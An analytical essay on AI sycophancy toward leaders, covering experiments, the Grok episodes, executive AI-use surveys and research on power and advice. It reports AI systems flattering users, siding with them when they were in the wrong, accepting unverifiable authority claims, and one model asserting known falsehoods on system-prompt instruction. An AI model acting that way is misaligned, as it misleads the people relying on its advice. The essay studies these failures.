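Leaders often mention their position when they ask for advice, or their prompt makes it obvious. If a model agreed more with a general than with a lieutenant who sent the same plan, average rates of sycophancy would understate the problem for leaders.

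Deferring to an expert isn't always sycophancy, though. A general who has fought in a valley for years and says the road is passable has given the model evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that can separate evidence from pressure. In one, a professor in the field insists that the answer is X. In another, the professor only hopes the answer is X, which has no bearing on whether it is. In a third, a user favours X but admits to being wrong about such things almost every time. A model that moves towards X in the second or third case is being sycophantic.

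The dementia care study warns that authoritative wording and requests for confirmation may systematically make a chatbot's guidance worse. It recommends that developers test models on scenarios from nursing, medicine and law, where some people routinely defer to others. Scenarios from cabinets and command staffs would also fit.

In a related measurement by Anthropic, its September model treated unverifiable claims of authority or permission as genuine more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, and about as readily as Mythos 5. The measurement covers users who claim authority to get help that the model would otherwise refuse. It suggests that a user's stated rank can change what a current model does, but not that the model would rate an acquisition more highly because a chief executive proposed it. A company could easily check this by submitting the same plan under a trainee's name and under the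 chief executive's.

The evidence on memory is also limited. In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. *AI Pandering* gives a reason to keep checking, because its chatbots adapted to views they had only inferred, and a chatbot with memory could carry such inferences into later conversations. Memory would also make starting a new chat a weaker defence for the chief executive, since the chatbot could have her opinion stored from an earlier conversation even if she leaves it out of the new prompt.

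### When the leader controls the model

A few leaders own the company that makes their chatbot. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok. In July 2025, just after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's position. The company changed the system prompt to stop this.

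In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and had one of the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to draw out absurd praise. This plausibly explains some of the sillier answers, since leading questions can get a chatbot to flatter almost anyone.

The July episode is more worrying for this topic. On xAI's account, nobody had told Grok to consult Musk's opinions, and it inferred that it should from information about who had made it. If Musk had asked about one of those subjects, Grok could have given him his own posts back as search results. But both episodes concern what Grok told other people, so they don't show that it agreed with Musk more than with anyone else when he was the one asking.

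Leaders who don't own an AI company can also have this kind of control, because any organisation that builds an assistant on a commercial model can write its system prompt. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to in a system prompt, if it judged the harm to be low. The person who writes the prompt for a chief executive's assistant probably works for her, and has the yes-man's usual reasons to make it agreeable. She could also have the prompt instruct the assistant to raise objections to every plan.

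### Can training remove the bias?

Developers have tried to train sycophancy out of models for years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports an early attempt that used artificial examples to make models less responsive to the user's opinion. The method worked, but the researchers tested it only on false sums, so they couldn't show that a trained model would still accept a correct answer. A model that disagreed with everything would have passed. Anthropic's "wet blanket" measure is one way to detect such indiscriminate disagreement.

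Much of this work may soon be automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. The agents had to improve the models' scores on several safety tests at once without much loss of general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained for, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

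Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers had only one attempt. But starting the agents off with the human ideas did not improve the agents' results, which suggests that they were not short of ideas.

This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce any form of sycophancy that somebody can measure. The title's phrase "well-characterized" is an important limit, because an agent needs a score to improve. Scores exist for agreement with false claims and for excessive praise, but they are much harder to create for strategic advice, which has no agreed right answer.

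Conlon and Schwardmann's checklist of considerations partly gets around this problem, because it measures one-sidedness even when nobody knows the best choice. Developers could write similar checklists for past acquisitions or military plans and train models to raise considerations on both sides equally often, whichever way the user leans. These checklists would still omit whatever is unique to the chief executive's deal.

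## Do conversations with chatbots shift beliefs?

A chatbot that favours its user's side may not change her beliefs, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how often it does. Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot told to agree made political attitudes slightly more extreme, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less extreme. Both studies were large and careful, so their results probably differ because they tested different things. Three more experiments, on a number puzzle, personal quarrels and a voting system, help show which differences matter. All these experiments studied individuals, so they provide evidence about how advice changes a leader's own beliefs, but not about what she passes on to colleagues.

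### A number puzzle

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University, provides the clearest evidence that a default model can make people surer without making them better informed. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Most people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed triples that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. The actual rule was that the numbers increase, so these triples all passed and people grew sure of a rule that was too narrow.

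Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supply the triples. Each of their 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated the guess from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). The chatbot then showed another triple and the participant guessed again, for three rounds in all. The table gives the results for four versions of the chatbot.

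| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess (2-8-14, for example) | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess (8-10-12, for example) | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (the default model) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. The other differences in success are less certain. The default model did worse than the contradicting version, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test, and the difference between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance. Contradicting triples may have helped less than random ones because a triple like 2-8-14 suggests another narrow rule, "going up by six".

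Flattery doesn't seem to have caused the problem. In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but didn't tell it how to choose triples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is twice the rate with the default model, though still far below the rate with random triples.

Confidence rose by only 5.4 points among users of the default model, and they might have become that much surer just by sticking with a guess for three rounds, since the experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot. The change was larger among people who saw random triples. They lost 57 points of confidence although fewer than a third of them found the rule, so most must have learned that their guess was wrong without learning what was right. More of them quit before the final rating than in the confirming group (16% against 2%), but too few to explain the fall. Users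 of the default model mostly kept both their wrong guess and their confidence in it.

A chief executive could do the same with a rule about acquisitions. Suppose she believes that deals in her industry succeed when the two companies share customers. She asks for examples and gets three real ones. She never hears about the successful deals between companies with no customers in common, which would have shown her that the rule is too narrow.

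### Why confirming examples teach nothing

Batista and Griffiths also argue mathematically that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Like Chandra and colleagues, they assume that the user takes the chatbot's evidence for a fair sample. But their chatbot instead supplies the evidence that would turn up if the user's stated hypothesis were true.

Suppose the chief executive is 70% sure that the competitor is growing because its product is better and 30% sure that it is growing because of heavy discounts. If the product is the reason, four customer comments in five praise the product and one mentions the price. If discounts are the reason, the proportions are reversed. She names one of the two explanations, with a 70% chance of naming the product, and the chatbot gives her a comment typical of whichever she named. The chance that the comment praises the product is:

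$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

Praise for the product would raise her confidence in that explanation to 90%, and a comment about price would lower it to 37%. Across many executives in her position, the average afterwards is:

$$0.62 \times 0.903 + 0.38 \times 0.368 = 0.70$$

Average confidence in the product explanation has not changed, and these comments would have left it unchanged whichever explanation was true. If discounts were the real reason and the comments had come from real customers, average confidence would have dropped to 48% after one comment.

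Each executive still becomes surer. If the chatbot keeps supplying comments that match the explanation she named first, about 70% of executives end up nearly certain of the product explanation and about 30% nearly certain of the discount explanation. Their beliefs were divided the same way at the start, so they have become more certain without learning which explanation is correct.

This argument is about a chatbot that gives only evidence that the user's hypothesis predicts. The default model came close to that in the puzzle, where its results were statistically equivalent to those of the confirming version. People solving a puzzle about even numbers also have no other evidence to rely on. Batista and Griffiths say it is not yet known whether the same thing happens with deeply held political or social beliefs, which may be harder to shift.

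### Being told you were in the right

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) studied people's beliefs about whether they had behaved well in a quarrel. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Their headline figure, that the models did so "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread.

The "49% more often" figure is a difference in percentage points. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, according to the preprint's counts. The models ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, which is about 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. If "49% more often" were a ratio, the models would have endorsed only 58% of actions.

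These percentages exclude most replies, because advice often takes no explicit position. Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and humans 12%, so the models did so about twice as often by either measure. The humans were newspaper columnists and writers of popular Reddit comments, who may be blunter than an executive's colleagues. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had decided the user was in the wrong.

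Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of those disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The differences were smaller, at 1.04 points for being in the right and 0.49 points for willingness to repair the relationship.

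These effects are large for one conversation, but they measure the difference between two extremes. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. No participants talked to a neutral chatbot or went without one, so the gap of 1.04 points could come from the praise, the criticism, or both. The researchers acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

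They did check that their agreeable chatbot was realistic. They gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found that both endorsed users about as often as the agreeable version did. That suggests the experiment shows roughly what a default model does compared with a harsh critic. (The conversations already included the experimental chatbot's earlier replies, which may have influenced what the ordinary models wrote next.)

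Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and her co-author Cinoo Lee, later ran the missing comparison. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. The questions were not identical to the earlier ones, but the result suggests that much of the original gap came from the disapproving chatbot.

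The advice influenced people even when they knew it came from software. In one of the imagined disputes, half of the participants believed that a human had written the reply. They trusted it more than the others did, but the supportive reply shifted both groups' judgements by about the same amount. An executive who says she is sceptical of chatbots may therefore be influenced as much as anyone else.

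### One-sided facts and a flattering tone

Agreeable chatbots usually combine selective facts with compliments, so it is hard to tell which changes people's minds. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the two separately. The topic was ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Few people have firm views on it. Participants used an AI search assistant that offered information for or against the system, in a neutral or highly flattering tone.

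The one-sided information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. The researchers assigned the information at random, so it matched some participants' leanings and went against others'. The experiment therefore did not test agreement itself. It shows that a slanted selection of facts can change people's attitudes, and a chatbot provides such a selection when it mostly picks facts on the user's side. Similarly, of the three features Conlon and Schwardmann compared in their chatbot's replies, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them least.

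The effect of flattery is harder to reconcile with earlier results, because Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style did not change how right people felt they were. But compliments are different from friendliness, and may matter more when the user has no opinion to defend. Both the slant and the flattery had less effect on participants who already knew about ranked-choice voting. The slant had more effect on people who think of machines as inherently objective.

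### How the experiments differ

The table compares these studies with the earlier ones on five features that could explain why their results disagree. It includes two studies of ordinary conversation: the main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which lasted three weeks, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, in which Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

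| Study | Chatbot tested | Compared with | Outcome | Length | User's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Default and instructed | Unrelated chat, disagreeing chatbot | Political attitudes, certainty | One short chat | An opinion |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default and instructed | No chat | Mostly paid choices, certainty | One short chat per decision | Small sums |
| Batista and Griffiths | Default and instructed | Random or contradicting examples | Finding a rule, confidence | Three rounds | Almost none |
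| Cheng and colleagues | Instructed in live chats | Disapproving chatbot | Being in the right, willingness to repair | One reply or one chat | A real quarrel, in one experiment |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Instructed | Opposite slant, neutral tone | Attitude to a policy | One short chat | An opinion |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructed | Neutral chatbot, challenging chatbot, no AI | Certainty, views of self and others | 12 chats in three weeks | Own personal problems |
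| Naveed and Fain | Default and instructed | Objective chatbot | Policy opinions, confidence | Three short chats | An opinion |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. In Rathje and colleagues' work, the agreeable chatbot raised extremity and the disagreeable one lowered it almost as much. An experiment with only those two chatbots could have found nearly double the effect, all of it seemingly due to sycophancy. In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one.

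That can't explain why Rathje and colleagues' results differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's, because both studies had a group that received no relevant advice. The chatbot's instructions explain more of the difference. Rathje and colleagues found a shift towards the extreme only when they told the chatbot to agree, and a similar instruction removed most of the moderation that Conlon and Schwardmann otherwise found. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest.

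However, default models differ from one task to another. Naveed and Fain's default model was already agreeable. On one standard test, it gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72% of the time, while a neutral model would do so 50% of the time. Telling it to be even more agreeable made little difference to how often participants changed their opinions, which they did in 36–39% of discussions with each of the four versions. In Batista and Griffiths' puzzle, the default model also worked much like the version told to confirm.

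The best explanation for this is probably how much contrary information the default model offers. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for help with a decision, 38% of the considerations the model raised went against their leaning. In the puzzle, people stated a guess and mostly got examples that fitted it. A leader could get either kind of reply from the same model, depending on whether she asks for help with a decision or for examples of something she already believes. No experiment has varied the number of opposing facts while keeping everything else about the chatbot the same.

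Money might matter because people who can lose it have a reason to take objections seriously. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly paid people according to their choices, and the other studies did not. Nobody has put the same question to paid and unpaid participants, so this explanation is untested. And unpaid participants' attitudes don't always become more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the chatbot but hardly changed attitudes to the cars.

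One good study has tested longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to use no AI or to have 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The conversations were about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship, where agreement could do harm. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly in all the chatbot groups. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one did not make people less humble about their opinions or more inclined to rate themselves above average. That last result conflicts with what Rathje and colleagues found after a single political chat.

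This counts against the idea that the effects of flattery simply add up. But the feedback argument is about one belief going through many rounds of agreement, and the trial did not follow a belief in that way, because the chatbot kept no memory between conversations and participants picked a topic from a list each time. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot weren't significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one, but they were more willing to act on its advice. For a leader, that willingness could matter as much as greater certainty.

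A personal stake could make people easier for a chatbot to sway, because they might cling to a flattering account of their own behaviour, or harder, because they might know too much about the situation. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a supportive reply had about half as much effect on people discussing their own quarrel as on people in the first imagined dispute. But the real quarrels were more ambiguous, and those participants had a conversation instead of reading a single reply, so the difference can't be attributed to the stake alone.

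### Extremity and confidence

Only two experiments have tested whether a default model makes people's positions more extreme than they would be without advice. One found no significant effect, and the other found that positions became more moderate. Chatbots told to take the user's side can make attitudes a few points more extreme when they supply facts. The effects reported by Cheng and colleagues appear larger, and their measure, how right people thought they had been, partly reflects extremity. But the comparison was with a disapproving chatbot, so the results don't show how far agreement alone moved anyone. A chief executive who asks an ordinary chatbot a neutral question about the acquisition probably won't want to pay more as a result.

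The evidence on confidence is more worrying, though part of the increase in confidence is unrelated to flattery. In Naveed and Fain's study, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the agreeable versions and the objective one. Talking a question through seems to make people surer of their answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's default model likewise made people more certain of their choices, while their more supportive version also made them more certain that their initial leaning was right.

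Sycophancy is clearer in how rarely people lose confidence. In Naveed and Fain's study, confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot but only 3.6% with the default model, although the overall difference between the four chatbot versions fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The same pattern was much stronger in the number puzzle, where random examples greatly reduced people's confidence in wrong guesses and the default model left it intact.

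Whether the extra confidence does harm depends on whether people have also learned something. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank, so the extra confidence was partly justified. Almost everyone who used the default model in the puzzle was still wrong at the end, so their extra confidence was unjustified. Executives can't easily tell which case they are in, because a conversation that confirms a plan feels much the same whether or not the plan has survived a real test.

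### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would need people with a real decision to make and an outcome that researchers could check within months. For example, it could study managers forecasting sales of a product they are about to launch. Each manager would discuss the forecast several times over a few weeks with a chatbot that retains their earlier conversations. Researchers would randomly assign each manager to one of six conditions.

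| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No advice | How beliefs change with time and ordinary work |
| A balanced written briefing | What information does without a conversation |
| The default model | What managers get from an ordinary chatbot |
| A chatbot told to agree, with facts on both sides | What agreement does when the facts are balanced |
| A chatbot told to agree, with supporting facts only | What selective facts add |
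| A chatbot told to challenge | How much of the usual gap comes from criticism |

Within each condition, half of the managers would earn a bonus for accuracy, to test whether money matters. Half would work on their own product and half on a colleague's, to test the effect of a personal stake. Before the first conversation and after each one, every manager would forecast sales and say how likely the forecast was to fall within 10% of actual sales. The forecasts would measure extremity, the stated likelihoods would measure confidence, and the gap between forecast and actual sales would measure error.

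The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two conditions. If the managers' first forecasts predicted their last ones well (a correlation of 0.8), about 565 in each would be enough, or roughly 3,400 in all. Too few chief executives would be willing to take part, so results from managers would have to be applied to them with some caution.

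If forecasts in the default condition became more extreme with each conversation while those in the first two conditions did not, the feedback argument would hold for ordinary chatbots. If the default forecasts became less extreme and more accurate, the information in the advice would have had more effect than the flattery. Existing studies suggest a third possibility, that the forecasts and their errors would stay about the same and only the managers' confidence would grow.

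## Are leaders more susceptible than other users?

Almost all participants in the experiments on belief were ordinary members of the public who were paid to take part. Whether the results apply to people in power is the third point in dispute. Leaders could be easier to sway because power tends to make people surer of their own opinions, or harder because they know their business and have staff to check facts. Nobody seems to have compared how the same chatbot affects leaders and other people. The evidence consists of surveys and records of how leaders use AI, one experiment with managers, and older research on power and advice. It covers leaders' own habits and judgements, not their influence on colleagues.

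### How much executives use AI

The most reliable figures come from survey panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia whether they personally used AI in a typical working week. The surveys ran between November 2025 and January 2026.

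| Answer | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour a week | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours a week | 24% |
| More than 5 hours a week | 7% |

Average AI use was about an hour and a half a week. In the American and British panels, chief executives used AI more than finance chiefs did. Use was growing quickly. In Britain, the share of executives who didn't use AI at all fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, so use is probably higher in late 2026.

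These panels are unusually trustworthy because recruiters for the American and British ones telephone each person to confirm their job, and participants receive no pay. Yotzov and colleagues cite research suggesting that in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives, up to 80% of respondents may be impostors. But their question covers any AI technology, not just chatbots, and doesn't ask what the executives use it for, which could be anything from tidying up emails to planning a takeover. Many of the firms are also small (the German panel accepts companies with a single employee), so the typical respondent doesn't run a multinational.

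Commercial surveys describe much heavier reliance. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% of British business leaders use AI to make most of their decisions and that 46% rely on it more than on colleagues' advice. The figures come from Confluent, a data software company that benefits if executives think their competitors rely on AI. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports that the survey covered 200 chief executives, managing directors and other top executives, 65% of whom said decision-making had become less collaborative since they adopted AI.

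Confluent's 62% is hard to reconcile with the central banks' panels, in which only 31% of executives used AI for more than an hour a week. If the two samples were alike, at least half of the people who said they made most of their decisions with AI would be using it for an hour a week or less. Decision Marketing says the businesses in Confluent's survey had already adopted AI, which may explain part of the gap. The rest may come from a loose idea of what it means to "use AI" for a decision. Readers could also easily count the survey twice. In *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI*, Wilkins credits it to 3Gem, the agency that carried it out, and doesn't mention Confluent.

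A survey of 5,000 office workers by the company Section has a similar problem. According to People Matters, 19% of executives said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2% of non-managers. In the central banks' panels, only 7% of executives used AI for more than five hours a week. It seems more likely that some executives overestimate what AI does for them, or that Section reached unusually keen users, than that executives get a great deal done with AI in very little time.

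There is less information about what executives ask. Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper* (2026), an article in the consultancy's own magazine, quotes George Westerman, an MIT lecturer who has trained several chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, as saying they are "just using it as a substitute for a search engine". But the article opens with a chief executive who questions a chatbot past midnight about an acquisition and comes away confident enough to go ahead. He asks how the deal would cope with unlikely disasters and how shareholders would react. These aren't leading questions, but the answers reassure him anyway. The article gives no name, company or date, so the story may only be an illustration.

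### Ministers and heads of government

The best record of a politician's prompts is the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, which somebody requested under freedom of information law in February 2025, when he was Britain's technology secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) contains seven questions that Kyle asked in his official role. Two were about which podcasts he should appear on, two were about the meaning of "digital inclusion", and two were requests for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. None described a plan and asked for an opinion on it, so ChatGPT had little opportunity to flatter him.

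The remaining question, about policy, was "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" ChatGPT agreed that adoption had been relatively slow and listed ten reasons, from cost to a lack of government support. It gave no figures and didn't compare Britain with other countries. Kyle may well have been right that adoption was slow, but if he had been wrong, he wouldn't have learned it from this answer. Researchers count accepting a user's framing in this way as social sycophancy.

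In an interview that the newspaper Dagens industri published on 3 August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, said he used AI quite often, if only for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes two of his typical questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Dubois and colleagues found that questions draw far less sycophancy than statements, so his are well phrased in that respect, but the second still reveals what the government currently thinks. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that his admission drew criticism and that his spokesperson said he didn't use sensitive information. Withholding that information protects state secrets, but it also means the chatbot gives its second opinion without some of the most important facts.

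The United Arab Emirates has gone much further by making AI advice part of government procedure. In June 2025, the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* said that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the system as an advisory member of those boards.

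In September 2026 the cabinet also approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. They are also to work with ministers around the clock and follow up on decisions.

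This design could work better or worse than a minister chatting alone with an AI. The advisers start from a formal proposal, which may contain fewer leading questions than a private chat. But they also relate each proposal to national priorities, which the country's leaders set, and draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Whoever approves the sources can decide which facts ministers see. The announcement mentions safeguards for confidentiality and cybersecurity, but no check on whether the advisers ever tell ministers that a proposal is bad.

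The documented political uses range from looking up definitions to reviewing laws. They confirm that people in power consult these systems, but they don't show that anyone's beliefs changed as a result.

### Three hundred managers and one share price

One experiment did measure managers' judgement before and after AI advice. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in the Harvard Business Review article *Research*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip company whose stock had soared during the AI boom. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives the details. The managers looked at a chart of recent prices and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own. Afterwards, everyone made a second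 forecast.

| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy, compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals (a sign of overconfidence) | More common | Less common |

The managers became more optimistic, seemingly more confident, and less accurate, which at first glance is what people who worry about AI advice to leaders would predict.

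The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks. All of the roughly 300 forecasters were predicting the same share price on the same day, so a different month could have reversed the finding even if the conversations had been identical. Suppose both groups started with an average forecast of $130. ChatGPT would have raised one group's average to $135.11, and discussion with peers would have lowered the other's to $127.80. If the price ended the month at $125, the ChatGPT group's error would have doubled from $5 to about $10, and the peer group's would have shrunk to about $3. If it ended at $140, the ChatGPT group's error would have halved from $10 to about $5, and the peer group's would have grown to about $12.

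The measure of confidence has a flaw too. A forecast of $131.47 is more precise than one of $130, but if ChatGPT gave figures to the cent, some managers may have copied the format without feeling surer. The researchers could have asked people how likely their forecast was to fall within $10 of the actual price.

As Çelebi describes it, the experiment also had no control group of managers who consulted nobody. Such managers might have raised or lowered their forecasts after looking at the chart again. The $7.31 gap between the groups therefore combines the effect of consulting ChatGPT with the effect of consulting peers. The ChatGPT group also used a version without live market data, which current chatbots can look up.

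Even if ChatGPT caused all of the change, flattery may have played no part. Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer five explanations, and none is that ChatGPT agreed with the user. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from past growth, and it lacks the unease a person feels when a price has climbed very high. Its detailed, confident answers may have impressed the managers, and having such a tool may have made them feel they knew everything. The fifth explanation is that members of the other group moderated their views to avoid looking naive. A sycophantic chatbot would have encouraged the pessimists to lower their forecasts, but an average can't show whether ChatGPT did.

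The experiment's main limitation is that it included only managers and executives. Students or online volunteers might have raised their forecasts by $5 as well, or by $10. The experiment does show that professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from AI advice on a subject outside their own company. This matters because Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary participants made smaller errors after talking to a default model.

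### Power and other people's advice

Psychologists were studying how power affects advice-taking long before chatbots arrived. In the usual experiment, people estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate, and may then revise their own. Researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the adviser:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

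If the chief executive values the competitor at $100 million, a banker says $60 million, and she settles on $90 million, she has moved a quarter of the way and given the banker's advice a weight of 0.25. When two people are equally well informed, the best simple policy is to split the difference, a weight of 0.5. Most people give advice less weight than they should.

Power seems to make people more susceptible. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) first surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them in full-time work. Each rated their own power at work and confidence in their own judgement, and about four coworkers rated how open that person was to advice. People with more power were clearly more confident (a correlation of 0.42). Their coworkers rated them as less open to advice, but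 the difference was small and distinguishable from chance only after adjusting for other factors, such as whether the coworkers thought the person a good leader.

See and colleagues then had 63 students estimate the tuition fees of seven American universities and showed them the correct fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, as if they were another student's answers. Students who felt more powerful in their everyday relationships gave the advice less weight (a correlation of −0.33), apparently because they were surer of their first answers. In two further experiments, the researchers manipulated how powerful participants felt, and those made to feel powerful again gave advice less weight. In the last experiment, their final answers were also less accurate.

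Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found much larger effects in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*. Student participants wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over somebody or somebody had power over them. They then estimated people's weights from photographs, or the value of coins in a jar, with the help of an adviser's figures. The table gives the share of judgements in which participants ignored the advice completely.

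| Experiment and adviser | Remembered being powerless | Remembered having power |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a previous participant | 25.7% | 65.6% |
| 2: an adviser without practice | 23.3% | 67.7% |
| 2: an adviser who had practised | 9.4% | 75.5% |
| 3: an average performer | 31.0% | 53.3% |
| 3: a performer in the top 5% | 6.7% | 56.0% |

In the first experiment, a comparison group wrote about a trip to the supermarket and ignored 34.2% of the advice, so most of the gap between powerful and powerless participants comes from feeling powerful rather than powerless. The adviser's skill strongly affected how much advice the powerless ignored but had almost no effect on the powerful. Tost and colleagues think this is because expert advisers threaten a powerful person's standing. In the third experiment, powerful participants felt more competitive than powerless ones when the adviser was an expert,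 but not when the adviser was average.

These effects are surprisingly large for a few sentences about a memory, and See and colleagues found much weaker ones among people with real jobs. Another reason for caution is that Harvard has since concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. See and colleagues found an effect in the same direction without Gino's involvement, so the direction seems more reliable than the size.

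### Do powerful people discount agreement too?

Even if power makes people ignore advisers, these experiments don't show that it protects leaders from flattering chatbots, because they only measured responses to advice that differed from the person's own view. If the banker had also said $100 million, the bottom of the fraction would be zero and the weight on advice would be undefined. Tost and colleagues left out the three judgements where this happened. The data therefore don't include advice that agrees with the person, which is what a sycophantic chatbot gives.

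The same chatbot reply can moderate a leader or encourage her, depending on whether power leads her to discount every argument or only the objections. In the earlier example, the chatbot gives the chief executive five points for the deal and three against, and only one of the five is new to her. If she gives every point a quarter of its proper weight, she adds 0.25 for the new argument in favour and subtracts 0.75 for the three objections, so she still becomes slightly less keen. If she discounts only the objections, she adds 1 and subtracts 0.75, and becomes slightly keener.

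These researchers' explanations for their results suggest that leaders are more likely than other people to discount objections, but not agreement. See and colleagues think that powerful people resist advice because they are confident in their first judgement, which gives them a reason to dismiss only advice that contradicts it. Competitiveness would have the same effect, since an adviser who agrees isn't challenging anybody's standing. See and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pablo Briñol and colleagues (2007) in which people who felt powerful had more confidence in the thoughts behind their opinion of a vaccination policy. If a supportive reply gives a leader more thoughts in favour of her plan, power may make her more confident in those too.

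A leader could also be less guarded with a chatbot because it doesn't seem like a rival. In their fourth experiment, Tost and colleagues led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, and those participants again gave experts more weight than novices. A chief executive may see a chatbot as an assistant and listen to it more than to her finance director. Whether this helped or harmed her would depend on whether the chatbot raised good objections.

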